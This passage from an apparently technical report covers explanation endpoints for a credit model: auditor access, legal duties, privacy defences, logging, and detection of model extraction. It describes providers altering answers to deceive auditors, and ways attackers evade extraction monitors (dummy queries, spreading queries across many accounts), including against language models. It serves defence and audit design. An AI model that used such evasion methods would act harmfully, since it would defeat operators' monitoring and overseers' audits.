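The models were small and artificial, with five features, and the researchers trained each simulated auditor on cases with known answers, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to a real lender. The general pattern is easier to believe, because an auditor can see a gap in approval rates in the decisions themselves but can't distinguish a plausible substitute answer from a real one by looking at it.

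An auditor can also catch substituted answers without seeing inside the model, by checking some of them through another channel. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider may need to alter only a few answers to hide unfairness, and that the auditor's chance of detecting this depends on how many answers it verifies. Suppose the lender alters 20 of 1,000 answers. If the auditor verifies 50 chosen at random, for example by resubmitting those applications while posing as an ordinary customer, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered answer. Verifying 150 raises the chance to 96%. The paper's solution is to hide the audit questions from the provider so that it can't tailor its answers to them.

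A regulator that wants to compare approval rates for men and women should ask for more of the lender's decisions before asking for the model's weights. If it suspects the lender of treating auditors differently from customers, it needs internal access or a test the lender can't recognise.

### The case for limits

The information most useful to an auditor is also the most damaging if it leaks. A gradient reveals every weight of a linear model, influence scores can reveal who was in the training data, and the training records are people's financial histories. Casper and colleagues accept that some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct a model even if the developer never shared its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally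 carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues had argued two years earlier that employees may pose a greater risk of this than auditors, because AI developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

Researchers usually divide access into tiers. For the lender, they might look like this:

| Tier | What the auditor receives | What it helps the auditor check | What could leak |
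|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Decisions and ordinary explanations for inputs the auditor chooses | Approval rates; whether counterfactuals lead to approval | Whatever a caller with a large query budget could learn |
| Grey-box | Exact scores, full attributions and background averages | Whether the explainer works correctly | All the weights, if the model is linear |
| White-box | Weights, gradients and the ability to run other explainers | Whether explanations match the model; substituted answers | The whole model |
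| Outside-the-box | Training records, code, release history and internal test results | Why an explanation is wrong | Personal records and trade secrets |

For a linear model, grey-box access is barely safer than handing over the weights. A lender with such a model would do better to control what the auditor can take away.

A short deadline can make deep access much less useful, because it leaves the auditor no time to design new tests or investigate strange results. Charnock and colleagues define three overall levels for tests of advanced AI models and treat model access, background information and the length of the test as separate dimensions.

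Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders rarely get more than query access to the most advanced systems, and that developers decide how much access to give. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

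### Giving access safely

Many of these limits would be unnecessary if the auditor could study the model without being able to copy it. One option is a secure room at the lender's offices, where the auditor can read the weights and records but can't take files away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site work the most secure format. They think it is hard to arrange for the most advanced AI because governments may fear espionage. That concern would rarely stop a lender from hosting a domestic auditor.

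Auditors can also work remotely by sending their tests to the lender. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. The lender could use invented applications as the mock data. The auditor might receive the number of letters with wrong reasons and a few examples, but not the full store of letters. The lender would have to check that the results did not contain hidden weights or training records.

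If the developer and the auditor don't trust each other, they can run the audit in a trusted execution environment. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a design that keeps the weights secret from the auditor and the test data secret from the developer, so that the developer can't prepare for the test. The signed result includes hashes of the model and its code, so customers can later check that they are using the model the auditor tested.

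### A dishonest auditor and a stolen account

Tlaie and Farrell list a rogue contractor separately from an attacker who tricks an evaluator into revealing a password, and from an evaluator who carelessly leaves login details where others can find them. The lender needs different controls for each.

A dishonest auditor has authorized access, so login checks won't stop him. The lender can limit what he takes by giving him samples instead of whole files and by requiring a second person to approve exports. It can also have one auditor examine the weights and another read the applicants' letters, so that neither can combine the two to calculate people's incomes. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules also discourage misuse, since the lender knows who the auditor is and can sue him.

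A contract with the auditor doesn't bind a thief who has stolen the auditor's password, and the thief may be in another country. Stronger login checks, such as a physical security key, and restrictions on which computers can connect are more useful here. Charnock and colleagues also recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, which help for the same reason. If an audit takes two weeks, an account that stays open all year gives a thief about 26 times as long to use it as one that closes when the audit ends. Expiry does little against a dishonest auditor, who can copy what he wants during the two weeks.

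Export limits help against both, because a thief with ten minutes of access can do much less harm if the account can't download the whole store. They also hinder honest auditors, so the lender needs a quick way to approve larger samples and extensions. Someone outside the team under audit should make those decisions, since that team has the most to gain from refusing.

Confidentiality agreements need an exception for reporting wrongdoing. Tlaie and Farrell warn that legal safeguards should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An auditor who finds that a lender has been sending applicants false reasons must be free to tell the regulator, even if the evidence includes the lender's weights.

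## Who should get which explanation, and in what form?

An auditor may need to see a model's weights, while a declined applicant needs to know which of her details counted against her. The owner of an explanation endpoint can treat them differently by controlling who may request an explanation and what it contains. It is better to start with permissions, because they don't make anyone's explanation worse.

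### Permission to explain

The simplest arrangement is to have separate permissions for predictions and explanations. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform IAM permissions* lists the two separately, so a lender could let its website request predictions and only its complaints team request explanations. But Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, the service behind the explanation permission, on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027.

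Amazon's SageMaker Clarify makes the separation harder. When creating an endpoint, the owner uses a setting called EnableExplanations to choose which records the service explains. The setting can be true, false or a condition on the model's output. AWS's *The EnableExplanations expression* gives the example of explaining a record only if its probability is above 0.5, and a lender could write a similar condition to explain only declined applications. However, callers can override the owner's setting by sending their own value with a request, so a program that should receive only decisions could turn explanations on.

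An access policy can't prevent this. AWS's access-control documentation lists the SageMaker-specific conditions that a policy can place on each action. For calling an endpoint, they cover only the resource's tags and the target model's name. Amazon offers a condition for whether a request turns on remote debugging, but none for whether it turns on explanations.

The lender can work around the gap by running two endpoints, one with an explainer and one without, and granting most callers access only to the second. It can also put its own gateway in front of a single endpoint. The gateway should discard the caller's value and set the parameter itself. If it forwarded the caller's condition, it could leak a score it was supposed to hide. The caller could request an explanation on the condition that the score is above 0.5, see whether one came back, and then try 0.25 or 0.75. Ten requests would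 locate the score to within 0.001.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, although existing customers can keep using it (*Clarify availability change*). Amazon and Google now both point users to the open-source SHAP library, which computes attributions but does not control who receives them. More model owners will therefore have to build those access controls themselves.

KServe, an open-source system for serving models, has a *V1 Protocol* that gives explanations a web address ending in ":explain" and predictions one ending in ":predict", so the owner can restrict explanations with a traffic rule. The *Authorization Policy* documentation for Istio, a tool that often runs alongside KServe, describes rules that match requests by address and deny or audit them. KServe still supports V1 but recommends its successor, V2, which has no explanation address. An owner who upgrades without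 noticing this would lose the explanations, and might then serve them from a custom address that the old rule does not match.

KServe, Clarify and Vertex all return the prediction with the explanation. An owner who gives a caller permission to explain therefore can't hide scores by withholding permission to predict.

These permissions also don't depend on whose record the caller submits, so an applicant with permission to request explanations could send her neighbour's details or invented ones. The lender's own software has to check that each caller is entitled to the record. The easiest way is to accept an application number instead of a list of features, and to explain only decisions that the lender has already made. An attacker would then need real applications and could not tailor inputs to the attack, although a dishonest broker with hundreds of clients would still have many applications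 to use.

### What the law requires

To choose the safest explanation, a lender needs to know the least it must legally provide. Suppose the lender in the running example has customers in the EU and the US as well as in Britain. Britain kept the GDPR's right to an explanation when it left the EU, although new rulings from the EU's top court no longer bind British courts.

The GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" covers a company's fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the leading case on what the phrase means, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case, her credit score was good.

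In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that such a customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

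Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but the ruling does not let them decide this themselves. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must take the question to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court also ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. A lender should therefore expect that an authority may examine its weights, even if no applicant sees them.

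Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

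The date from which lenders must comply is less clear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems that control access to essential services. But the postponement covers only part of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date for provisions without their own date, so on its face Article 86 already applies.

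A lender could argue that Article 86 does not yet cover credit models, because the rule that classes credit scoring as high-risk is in the part of Chapter III postponed until December 2027. Complying now is safer and takes little extra work, since a letter that satisfies the GDPR would need only a few more words about the system's role. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is another reason to do so, as its rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, let borrowers ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment.

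American law is more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but the lender can't leave out a principal reason, and each reason must be a factor the system actually scored. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how that counted against her.

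The commentary also gives two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. For a linear model, this is the same calculation as a SHAP attribution, and the choice between the two averages is a choice of background data. The commentary accepts other methods if they give substantially similar results. A lender that compared applicants only with other declined applicants, as in the pipeline fault described earlier, would struggle to show that its method qualified.

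None of these laws requires raw attributions as the explanation. A list of twenty attribution values with no words might even fail the GDPR's requirement that information be intelligible. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest to requiring a number, since a lender that relies on a credit bureau's score must disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it.

However, the GDPR also lets people request a copy of their personal data, which probably includes any attributions about them. An applicant may therefore be able to request any attributions the lender has stored about her, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If the lender deletes the attributions after writing the letter, it has none to provide.

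Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires a live endpoint. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer a request, and Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A lender could meet both deadlines by post. An endpoint that explains decisions instantly may be good service, but the lender should justify it as that, not as a legal requirement.

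### Fewer features and coarser numbers

The law lets the lender withhold the numbers, but how much protection does this give? Suppose a thief steals the letter sent to the declined applicant with three missed payments. He already knows from a dishonest broker that each missed payment subtracts 0.06 from the score and that the average applicant has missed one.

| What the letter gives for missed payments | What the thief can infer |
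|---|---|
| −0.1200 | She missed exactly three |
| −0.12 | She missed exactly three |
| −0.1 | She missed two or three |
| "Large negative effect", meaning −0.10 or lower | She missed three or more |
| A place among the four main reasons | She missed two or more |

All five versions would alert her to a missed payment that was not hers. With the full numbers, she could also calculate that correcting the record would raise her score above the threshold. The coarser versions would not let her do this, so if she had only the four reasons, she would have to ask the lender to correct the record and reassess her.

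Coarser explanations may also be easier to use. In the FCA's experiment, people made worse judgements when they saw more of the algorithm's workings. This supports the claim only indirectly, because the experiment didn't compare a list of four reasons with 20 attributions.

Reasons in words protect the applicant better than they protect the model. There are 116,280 ways to choose and order four reasons from 20 features, so each letter reveals at most about 17 bits. The lender's 20 weights amount to about 200 bits, so 12 letters could in theory be enough to recover them. In practice a broker would need many more, because most letters would largely repeat what earlier ones had revealed. The ordered reasons could also help an attacker who chooses queries as AUTOLYCUS does, because they show which features matter most.

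A lender can make counterfactuals coarser too, but it must round them towards approval. Under the exact counterfactual, the model would approve the applicant with a card balance of £1,900 and a loan of £8,000. The lender could round these down to £1,500 and £7,500. The advice would still be correct as long as a lower balance and a smaller loan never reduce anyone's chance of approval. An attacker would then receive a point somewhere on the approved side of the decision boundary instead of one on the boundary itself. However, if the applicant follows the rounded advice exactly, she will clear £400 more debt and borrow £500 less than she needed to.

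The number of counterfactuals to send involves a similar conflict. Several different ones would let her choose the change that suits her, but would also show an attacker more of the model's decision boundary. One or two, chosen from changes she could realistically make, are probably a fair compromise. They should give only the target and leave out her current balance, since she already knows it and including it could reveal it to a thief.

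### Noise, clipping and masking

Some owners will want to keep numerical explanations, perhaps because customers have built software that uses them. These owners can alter the numbers before sending them. Clipping replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit, masking removes some values, and noise adds a random amount to each.

If the service adds fresh noise to each response, a caller can remove most of it by averaging repeated answers. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every attribution. A caller who requests the same explanation 100 times and averages the answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.005. The lender can prevent this by storing the noisy answer and reusing it, or by generating the noise from a secret key and the record so that the same application always gets the same noise.

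This does not stop the broker, because his clients differ. If the number of missed payments among 100 of them has a standard deviation of 1.5, he can fit a straight line through their attributions and estimate the weight with a typical error of about 0.003, which is about 6% of the true weight of 0.06. The noise could, however, badly mislead the applicant. Her two main reasons have attributions of −0.12 and −0.08, and there is a 29% chance that this much noise would reverse their order. With more noise, a main reason could drop off the list, and the lender would be giving false reasons. When the law requires the true reasons, it is better to leave out detail than to add noise.

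The published evidence on altered explanations is mixed. *DeepLeak*, the study of membership inference against 15 explanation methods, tested clipping, masking and calibrated noise on image models. Oksuz and colleagues report that these reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of explanation utility of at most 3.3%. This is the most encouraging result for owners who want to keep returning numerical explanations, because it covers many methods and measures lost utility as well as reduced leakage.

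At the lower end of the range, more than half of the leakage remained. Some explanations may have lost more utility than the 3.3% average, and a numerical measure of utility does not show whether people could still use them. The experiments tested membership inference, so they don't show whether the same changes would stop someone copying a model or reconstructing an applicant's income. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test this kind of defence against a fixed attacker, when a real one might adapt to it.

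In another experiment, altering the explanations had little effect on model extraction. Yan and colleagues attacked image models with an extraction method that learned from both predictions and explanations. They then altered the explanations with a technique based on the fast gradient sign method, which nudges each value slightly in the direction that most increases a chosen error. The copied model's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

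The altered explanations may have kept the structure the attacker needed, which is how Oksuz and colleagues interpret the result. Or the explanations may have contributed little to the attack in the first place, so altering them had little effect. A third run without any explanations would distinguish the two. An owner who tests a defence should always include that run, because it shows the most that any change to the explanations could achieve.

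A better approach is to remove what a particular attack uses while keeping what the recipient needs. For the stolen letter, that means leaving out the precise number, which the thief needs but the applicant doesn't. This is harder with a saliency map, because the outline that helps a doctor check a diagnosis may also help an attacker reconstruct the scan.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change what an organisation releases. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

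Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is small, the result is almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record was in the data, so nobody can learn much about that record from the result. The term δ, which is usually tiny, allows for some chance that the guarantee fails.

The definition limits every membership attack, including those not yet invented. If an attack wrongly flags a share F of non-members, it can catch at most e^ε · F + δ of the members. A second bound, derived by swapping the two datasets, is tighter when ε is large. The table applies both bounds to the four values of ε that Ezzeddine and colleagues used in their experiments on counterfactuals, with their δ of 0.00001.

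| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can catch while wrongly flagging 1% of others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.99% |

The best counterfactual attack on home-equity borrowers identified 5.13% of members at this false-positive rate. Training with ε = 1 would have guaranteed a lower rate, but ε = 3 would not. At ε = 10 the guarantee is almost meaningless, though the model may still resist the attacks people have tried.

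The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, ordinary training averages the weight changes computed from each record in a batch. DP-SGD first scales down any record's contribution that is larger than a set limit, then adds random noise to the total, so that no single record can have much influence on the finished model.

Patel and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, point out that the same guarantee covers any explanation the owner computes from the finished model alone. They add that many explainers also use other data, which training the model privately does not protect.

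The experiments by Ezzeddine and colleagues illustrate the exception. The researchers trained networks with DP-SGD but produced the counterfactuals with NICE, a tool that builds them from the nearest training records with a different outcome. The formal guarantee therefore covered the predictions but not the counterfactuals. To protect both, an owner needs an explainer that does not use the training data, or one that is itself differentially private.

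Ezzeddine and colleagues combined DP-SGD with active learning, which trains on fewer records by choosing the most informative ones. On their brainwave data, training began with 10% of the available records and added 50 at a time for up to 50 rounds, so the model used fewer than half of them. This helps the people whose records it never used, but it is less good for those whose records it selected, because the most informative records are often unusual ones that are already at greater risk. In the versions that chose the records first and applied DP-SGD afterwards, the selection also depended on private data, and the privacy guarantee did not cover it.

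The background data is easy to protect for a linear model, because the explainer needs only the average of each feature. Suppose the lender caps missed payments at ten and averages them over 500 applications. Replacing one application can change the average by at most 10 ÷ 500, or 0.02. To make all 20 averages private with a total ε of 1, the lender can allot 0.05 to each and add noise with a typical size of 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 0.4 missed payments. This would shift the attribution by about 0.024, enough to change the order of an applicant's reasons. With 50,000 applications, the noise would be a hundred times smaller and the shift about 0.0002, too small to notice. The lender adds the noise once and reuses the resulting averages for every applicant.

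None of this protects the applicant whose decision the lender is explaining, because her application is neither training data nor background data. In principle, the lender could apply differential privacy to her application too, by making her explanation almost equally likely for any other applicant. But an explanation that hardly depends on her details can't show her which of them led to the refusal. Oksuz and colleagues list the privacy of the explained record as an open problem. A weaker guarantee might work, such as one that hid income differences of up to £5,000 but revealed larger ones. Until someone develops and tests one, the lender has to rely on giving less detail and controlling who sees the letter.

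Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against model extraction, but it can reduce extraction as a side effect. Ezzeddine and colleagues made the counterfactual generator differentially private. Oksuz and colleagues report that extraction with these counterfactuals fell towards the level an attacker could reach without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. The owner should treat this as an experimental result about one kind of attack, not as part of the mathematical guarantee.

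Private training also has drawbacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that in Liu and colleagues' image experiments, practical settings of DP-SGD reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations. They also cite Pawelczyk and colleagues' warning that DP-SGD may move the decision boundary and make counterfactual advice harder to act on. Simpler measures against overfitting, such as stopping training early, also tend to reduce membership inference but offer no guarantee.

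The lender is probably at little risk from membership inference, so it should measure that risk before accepting the lower accuracy that comes with private training. A hospital that trains a model on a few hundred patients with a rare disease has a much stronger case for private training.

### One protected output beside an unprotected one

A defence can protect one output well and still fail because the service returns another. MemGuard defends against membership inference by slightly altering a model's confidence scores to confuse the attacker's classifier, but it does not alter explanations. When Liu and colleagues tested it against their explanation-guided attack, the attack still achieved AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 for LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM (which highlights image regions) and SmoothGrad. In a representative test without the defence, the AUCs were about 0.92 to 0.93, although the two tests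 may not have used identical settings.

The lender could make the same mistake with its scores. If it replaces the exact score of 0.41 with "declined" but still returns 20 exact attributions, a caller who knows the average score can work out the 0.41 from them. Rounding the score wouldn't hide it either. The lender has to decide on the whole response together and test it against an attacker who uses everything in it.

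Coarser explanations protect the model only if its predictions are coarse as well. If the lender replaces the attributions with reasons in words but its prediction endpoint returns exact scores for any input, a caller can still recover the linear model's weights and calculate the attributions for any applicant whose details they have.

### What each recipient should get

The lender can meet its legal duties with a letter that contains no attributions, and most of its staff don't need exact attributions either. Exact figures are useful mainly to the people who check whether the model and the explainer work correctly. These people are few and known to the lender, and they can often work with invented applications. A loan officer who reviews refusals needs to see more features than the applicant does, because a feature outside the top four may look wrong, but the officer can spot it from size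 bands without exact figures.

| Recipient | Purpose | Explanation given | Precision | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined applicant | Correct errors, contest the decision or apply again | Four main reasons, one counterfactual and a short account of how the system reached the decision | Reasons in words; amounts rounded to £500 towards approval; no score unless the law requires it | A thief learns what counted against her and roughly what would have got her approved |
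| Approved applicant who asks | Understand an automated decision | The procedure and the main factors that applied to her | Words only | A thief learns which factors mattered most |
| Broker | Advise a client | A copy of the client's letter, with the client's permission | Same as the letter | A broker with many clients can slowly build an approximate copy of the model |
| Loan officer | Review or overrule a decision | All 20 features, beside the application | Direction and size band | An officer could collect many cases or pass on applicants' details |
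| Developers and risk team | Find faults and validate the model | Full attributions, for invented applications where possible | Exact | The whole model; applicants' details if the team uses real cases |
| Supplier of the explainer | Repair a fault | Attributions for invented applications that reproduce the fault | Exact | The weights, if the model is linear |
| Auditor | Check explanations against decisions | Weights and a sample of full explanations, in a secure room | Exact | Copying by a dishonest auditor or someone with a stolen account |
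| Data protection authority or court | Rule on a trade-secret claim | The information that the lender wants to withhold | As the authority or court directs | The applicant may receive some of it if the lender loses |

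## What should be logged?

Even with access controls, a lender needs a log of the explanations it has sent. Its security team can search the log for callers who may be copying the model, and investigators can use it after a fault or theft to find the affected applicants. If an applicant disputes a refusal, the lender may also have to prove which reasons it gave and when.

### Which fields does the lender need?

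To detect copying of its model, the lender has to log who asked, about whom, and how much information they received. The caller and the data subject need separate fields because a broker who asks once about each of 200 clients makes as many requests as one who asks about 200 variations of a single client, but the second looks much more like probing. The log should also record the purpose of each query, since a supplier testing a fault may send the same kind of queries as someone trying to copy the model.

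A lender needs to log what each response contains as well as the number of requests, since one response might give four reasons in words and another might give 20 exact attributions. Oksuz and colleagues want attack studies to report how many values each response contains, how precise they are, how many alternatives the service returns and, where possible, how often the explainer calls the model. A lender needs the same figures to judge what a caller could have learned.

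An investigator needs the log to record the versions of the model and explainer, the hash of the background data and the random seed. If someone had replaced the background data in March, the lender could search for the new hash and list every applicant whose letter depended on the new data. To prove what it sent, the lender also needs the time, the recipient and a hash of the letter.

Suppose a broker requests an explanation for the declined applicant with three missed payments. The lender sends a letter with four reasons and one rounded counterfactual, and writes this record:

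| Field | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:32:07 UTC | All three |
| Request number | 880412, shared with the prediction log | All three |
| Caller | Broker 187, login key 3 | Detection |
| Data subject | Code S-7F2A, which replaces her name | Detection, investigation |
| Application | 48213, first version | Investigation, proof |
| Purpose | Reasons for a refusal | Detection |
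| Decision | Declined | Proof |
| Model and explainer | Model 2026-10; explainer 4.2 | Investigation |
| Background-data hash | 9c41…e07b | Investigation |
| Random seed | 90417, for the counterfactual search | Investigation |
| Kind of explanation | Ranked reasons and a counterfactual | Detection, proof |
| Values and precision | Four reasons in words; two amounts rounded to £500 | Detection |
| Alternatives returned | One counterfactual | Detection |
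| Internal model calls | 212 | Detection, investigation |
| Recipient | Broker 187, with a copy to the applicant | Proof |
| Letter hash | 51d8…a3f2 | Proof |
| Previous record's hash | e6b0…774c | Proof |

The record leaves out the applicant's name, income, score and attributions, as well as the reasons. Staff with permission can use the application number to find the letter and the application.

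### How PRADA detects copying

*PRADA* (2018) describes an early detector that researchers still use as a benchmark. It relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution. An honest caller's queries should produce distances that fit this pattern, but an attacker who makes synthetic queries by shifting real ones a fixed amount produces many distances of the same size.

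For each caller, PRADA works as follows:

1. It groups the new query with the caller's earlier queries that received the same answer, such as "declined".
2. It measures the distance from the new query to each query it has kept in that group, and adds the smallest distance to a list, D.
3. If this distance exceeds a threshold, it keeps the new query for later comparisons. The threshold is the mean of the kept queries' smallest distances minus their standard deviation, and it can rise but never fall.
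4. Once D contains more than 100 distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample.
5. It raises an alarm if W is below a chosen limit, δ. A value near 1 means that the distances fit a bell curve well.

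In the original tests on handwritten digits, a limit of 0.96 caused no false alarms and caught three attacks, after 120 to 5,560 queries. On traffic signs, a limit of 0.87 caused no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, with false alarms on 0.1% of honest query sequences. The 0.1% excludes a test that set off many false alarms, in which a car photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. A broker who tries several loan amounts for one client would produce similar clusters of queries.

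The PRADA paper also estimates that an attacker who knew the method could hide by adding at least three to ten times as many dummy queries, or could divide the queries among several accounts.

### What newer tests found

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that detectors like PRADA work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against callers who imitate honest ones. *D-ADD* (2025) tested this on image classifiers by comparing PRADA with a new detector that checks whether an account's latest 16 or 32 queries resemble the training data. The attackers in the test sent ordinary pictures from other datasets.

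*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) extends extraction detection to language models. It compares a window of recent queries with past honest traffic using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD adds the average similarity between queries within the window to the average within the honest sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution.

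A later benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested MMD and PRADA on windows of only 50 queries. One attack took its questions from a fixed pool, mostly real chat prompts. Another generated almost all its questions from templates and follow-ups.

Attackers can also spread their queries across accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by the company Anthropic that outsiders had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's models and train their own models on them. Khilar added 50 simulated attackers to real chat traffic and looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together.

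| Test | Detector | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D-ADD*, images | PRADA | 5%, fixed in advance | 0–82% |
| | New detector | 5%, fixed in advance | 94–100% |
| Liu, Guo and Dong, PRADA's original method | PRADA | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| Liu, Guo and Dong, windows of 1,500 queries | PRADA | 7.3% | 77.8% |
| | MMD | 0.3% | 100% |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, fixed pool | PRADA | 1 of 4 windows | 5% |
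| | MMD | 0 of 4 windows | 0% |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, templates | PRADA | 1 of 4 windows | 0% |
| | MMD | 0 of 4 windows | 100% |
| Khilar, 50 accounts sending maths questions | Account by account | 5.3% | 1% at most |
| | MMD | 11.6% | 60% |
| | Group monitor | 0.7% | 93% |

On language-model traffic, PRADA's original method flagged honest users slightly more often than attackers. But the benchmark's false-alarm figures are weak evidence because they come from only four windows of honest traffic. A detector that wrongly flagged 30% of such windows would still have a 24% chance of flagging none of the four.

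MMD's false-alarm rate was 0.3% in tests by its designers, Liu, Guo and Dong, but 11.6% in Khilar's, even though Khilar had aimed for 1%. This is probably because Liu, Guo and Dong drew their honest test queries from the same collection as the reference sample, while Khilar tested on queries from later weeks, when people were asking about different things. A lender should expect the same problem when interest rates change or a new product attracts different applicants.

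If the lender checked 200 brokers every week, a 0.3% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every two weeks, while a 7.3% rate would produce about 15 a week. The 0.3% rate came from windows of 1,500 queries, which a broker with 30 applications a week would take almost a year to fill. Shorter windows still caught callers who sent mainly attack queries. But when attack queries made up 10% of the traffic, cutting the window to 100 queries reduced detection from 93.6% to 4.8%.

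In a final test on 17 weeks of held-out traffic, Khilar's group monitor caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector caught them reliably while keeping false alarms low. Honest customers benchmarking the model also set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask a broker what he is doing, but it doesn't prove theft.

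The *D-ADD* system responds to suspicious queries with random labels. A lender can't do this, because a false alarm would give an honest applicant a random decision.

All four newer studies used images or text and monitored prediction queries. Little is known yet about how well these detectors would work on loan applications or requests for explanations.

### Short attacks and linked logs

An attack that uses counterfactuals may finish before a detector has enough data. With two possible decisions, the PRADA detector runs its first test on the 103rd query. Aïvodji and colleagues copied a credit-default model with 97% fidelity after 100 queries, when their attacker had records from the same source as the training data. Their comparison model, built without counterfactuals, reached 88.5%, probably by giving everyone the same answer.

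The attacker's queries also looked ordinary. He submitted realistic records, asked about each one once and did not choose later queries based on earlier answers. A broker with real clients would look the same, and if the lender explains only real applications, the distances between his queries would simply be the distances between real applications. For a linear model that returns exact attributions, he needs as few as two requests, which is too few for any test of query patterns to work. Detection is therefore useful only once the lender makes its explanations coarse enough that an attacker needs many of them.

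Logging only explanation requests also misses attackers who never request an explanation. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AUTOLYCUS, the attack that uses LIME or SHAP to choose its next query. They found that choosing features by their attributions worked no better overall than choosing them at random. LIME's cut-off values for each feature did help, but these are by default quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with similar data can estimate them without requesting explanations.

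Their own attack does so and requests only predictions. On models with continuous features, its fidelity was 7 percentage points higher than that of AUTOLYCUS with LIME's cut-offs. But the attacker received class probabilities and knew what type of model to train, so a service that returns only decisions would be harder to copy. If the service did return probabilities, the attack would appear only in the prediction log, not in the explanation log.

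Joining the two logs by request number reveals patterns that neither contains alone. In the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, the caller sends every record to both endpoints, whereas a normal broker would rarely ask why the lender approved someone. DualCF is easier to detect because the caller requests a counterfactual of a counterfactual. The lender can store a keyed hash of each full counterfactual record it returns, then check whether the same caller submits that record minutes later. An applicant who follows the advice may also submit those figures, but usually only after she has had time to pay down her debts. These checks take little compute, but they are untested, and an attacker who knew about them could try to evade them by adding delays or small changes.

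Linking accounts also helps detect campaigns. When Khilar's monitor was given 30% of the accounts in a campaign, it found 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts, but only with a threshold set using the test data and with the campaign's size known. Operators could find the first few accounts through shared payment details or devices, but collecting this information means holding more personal data.

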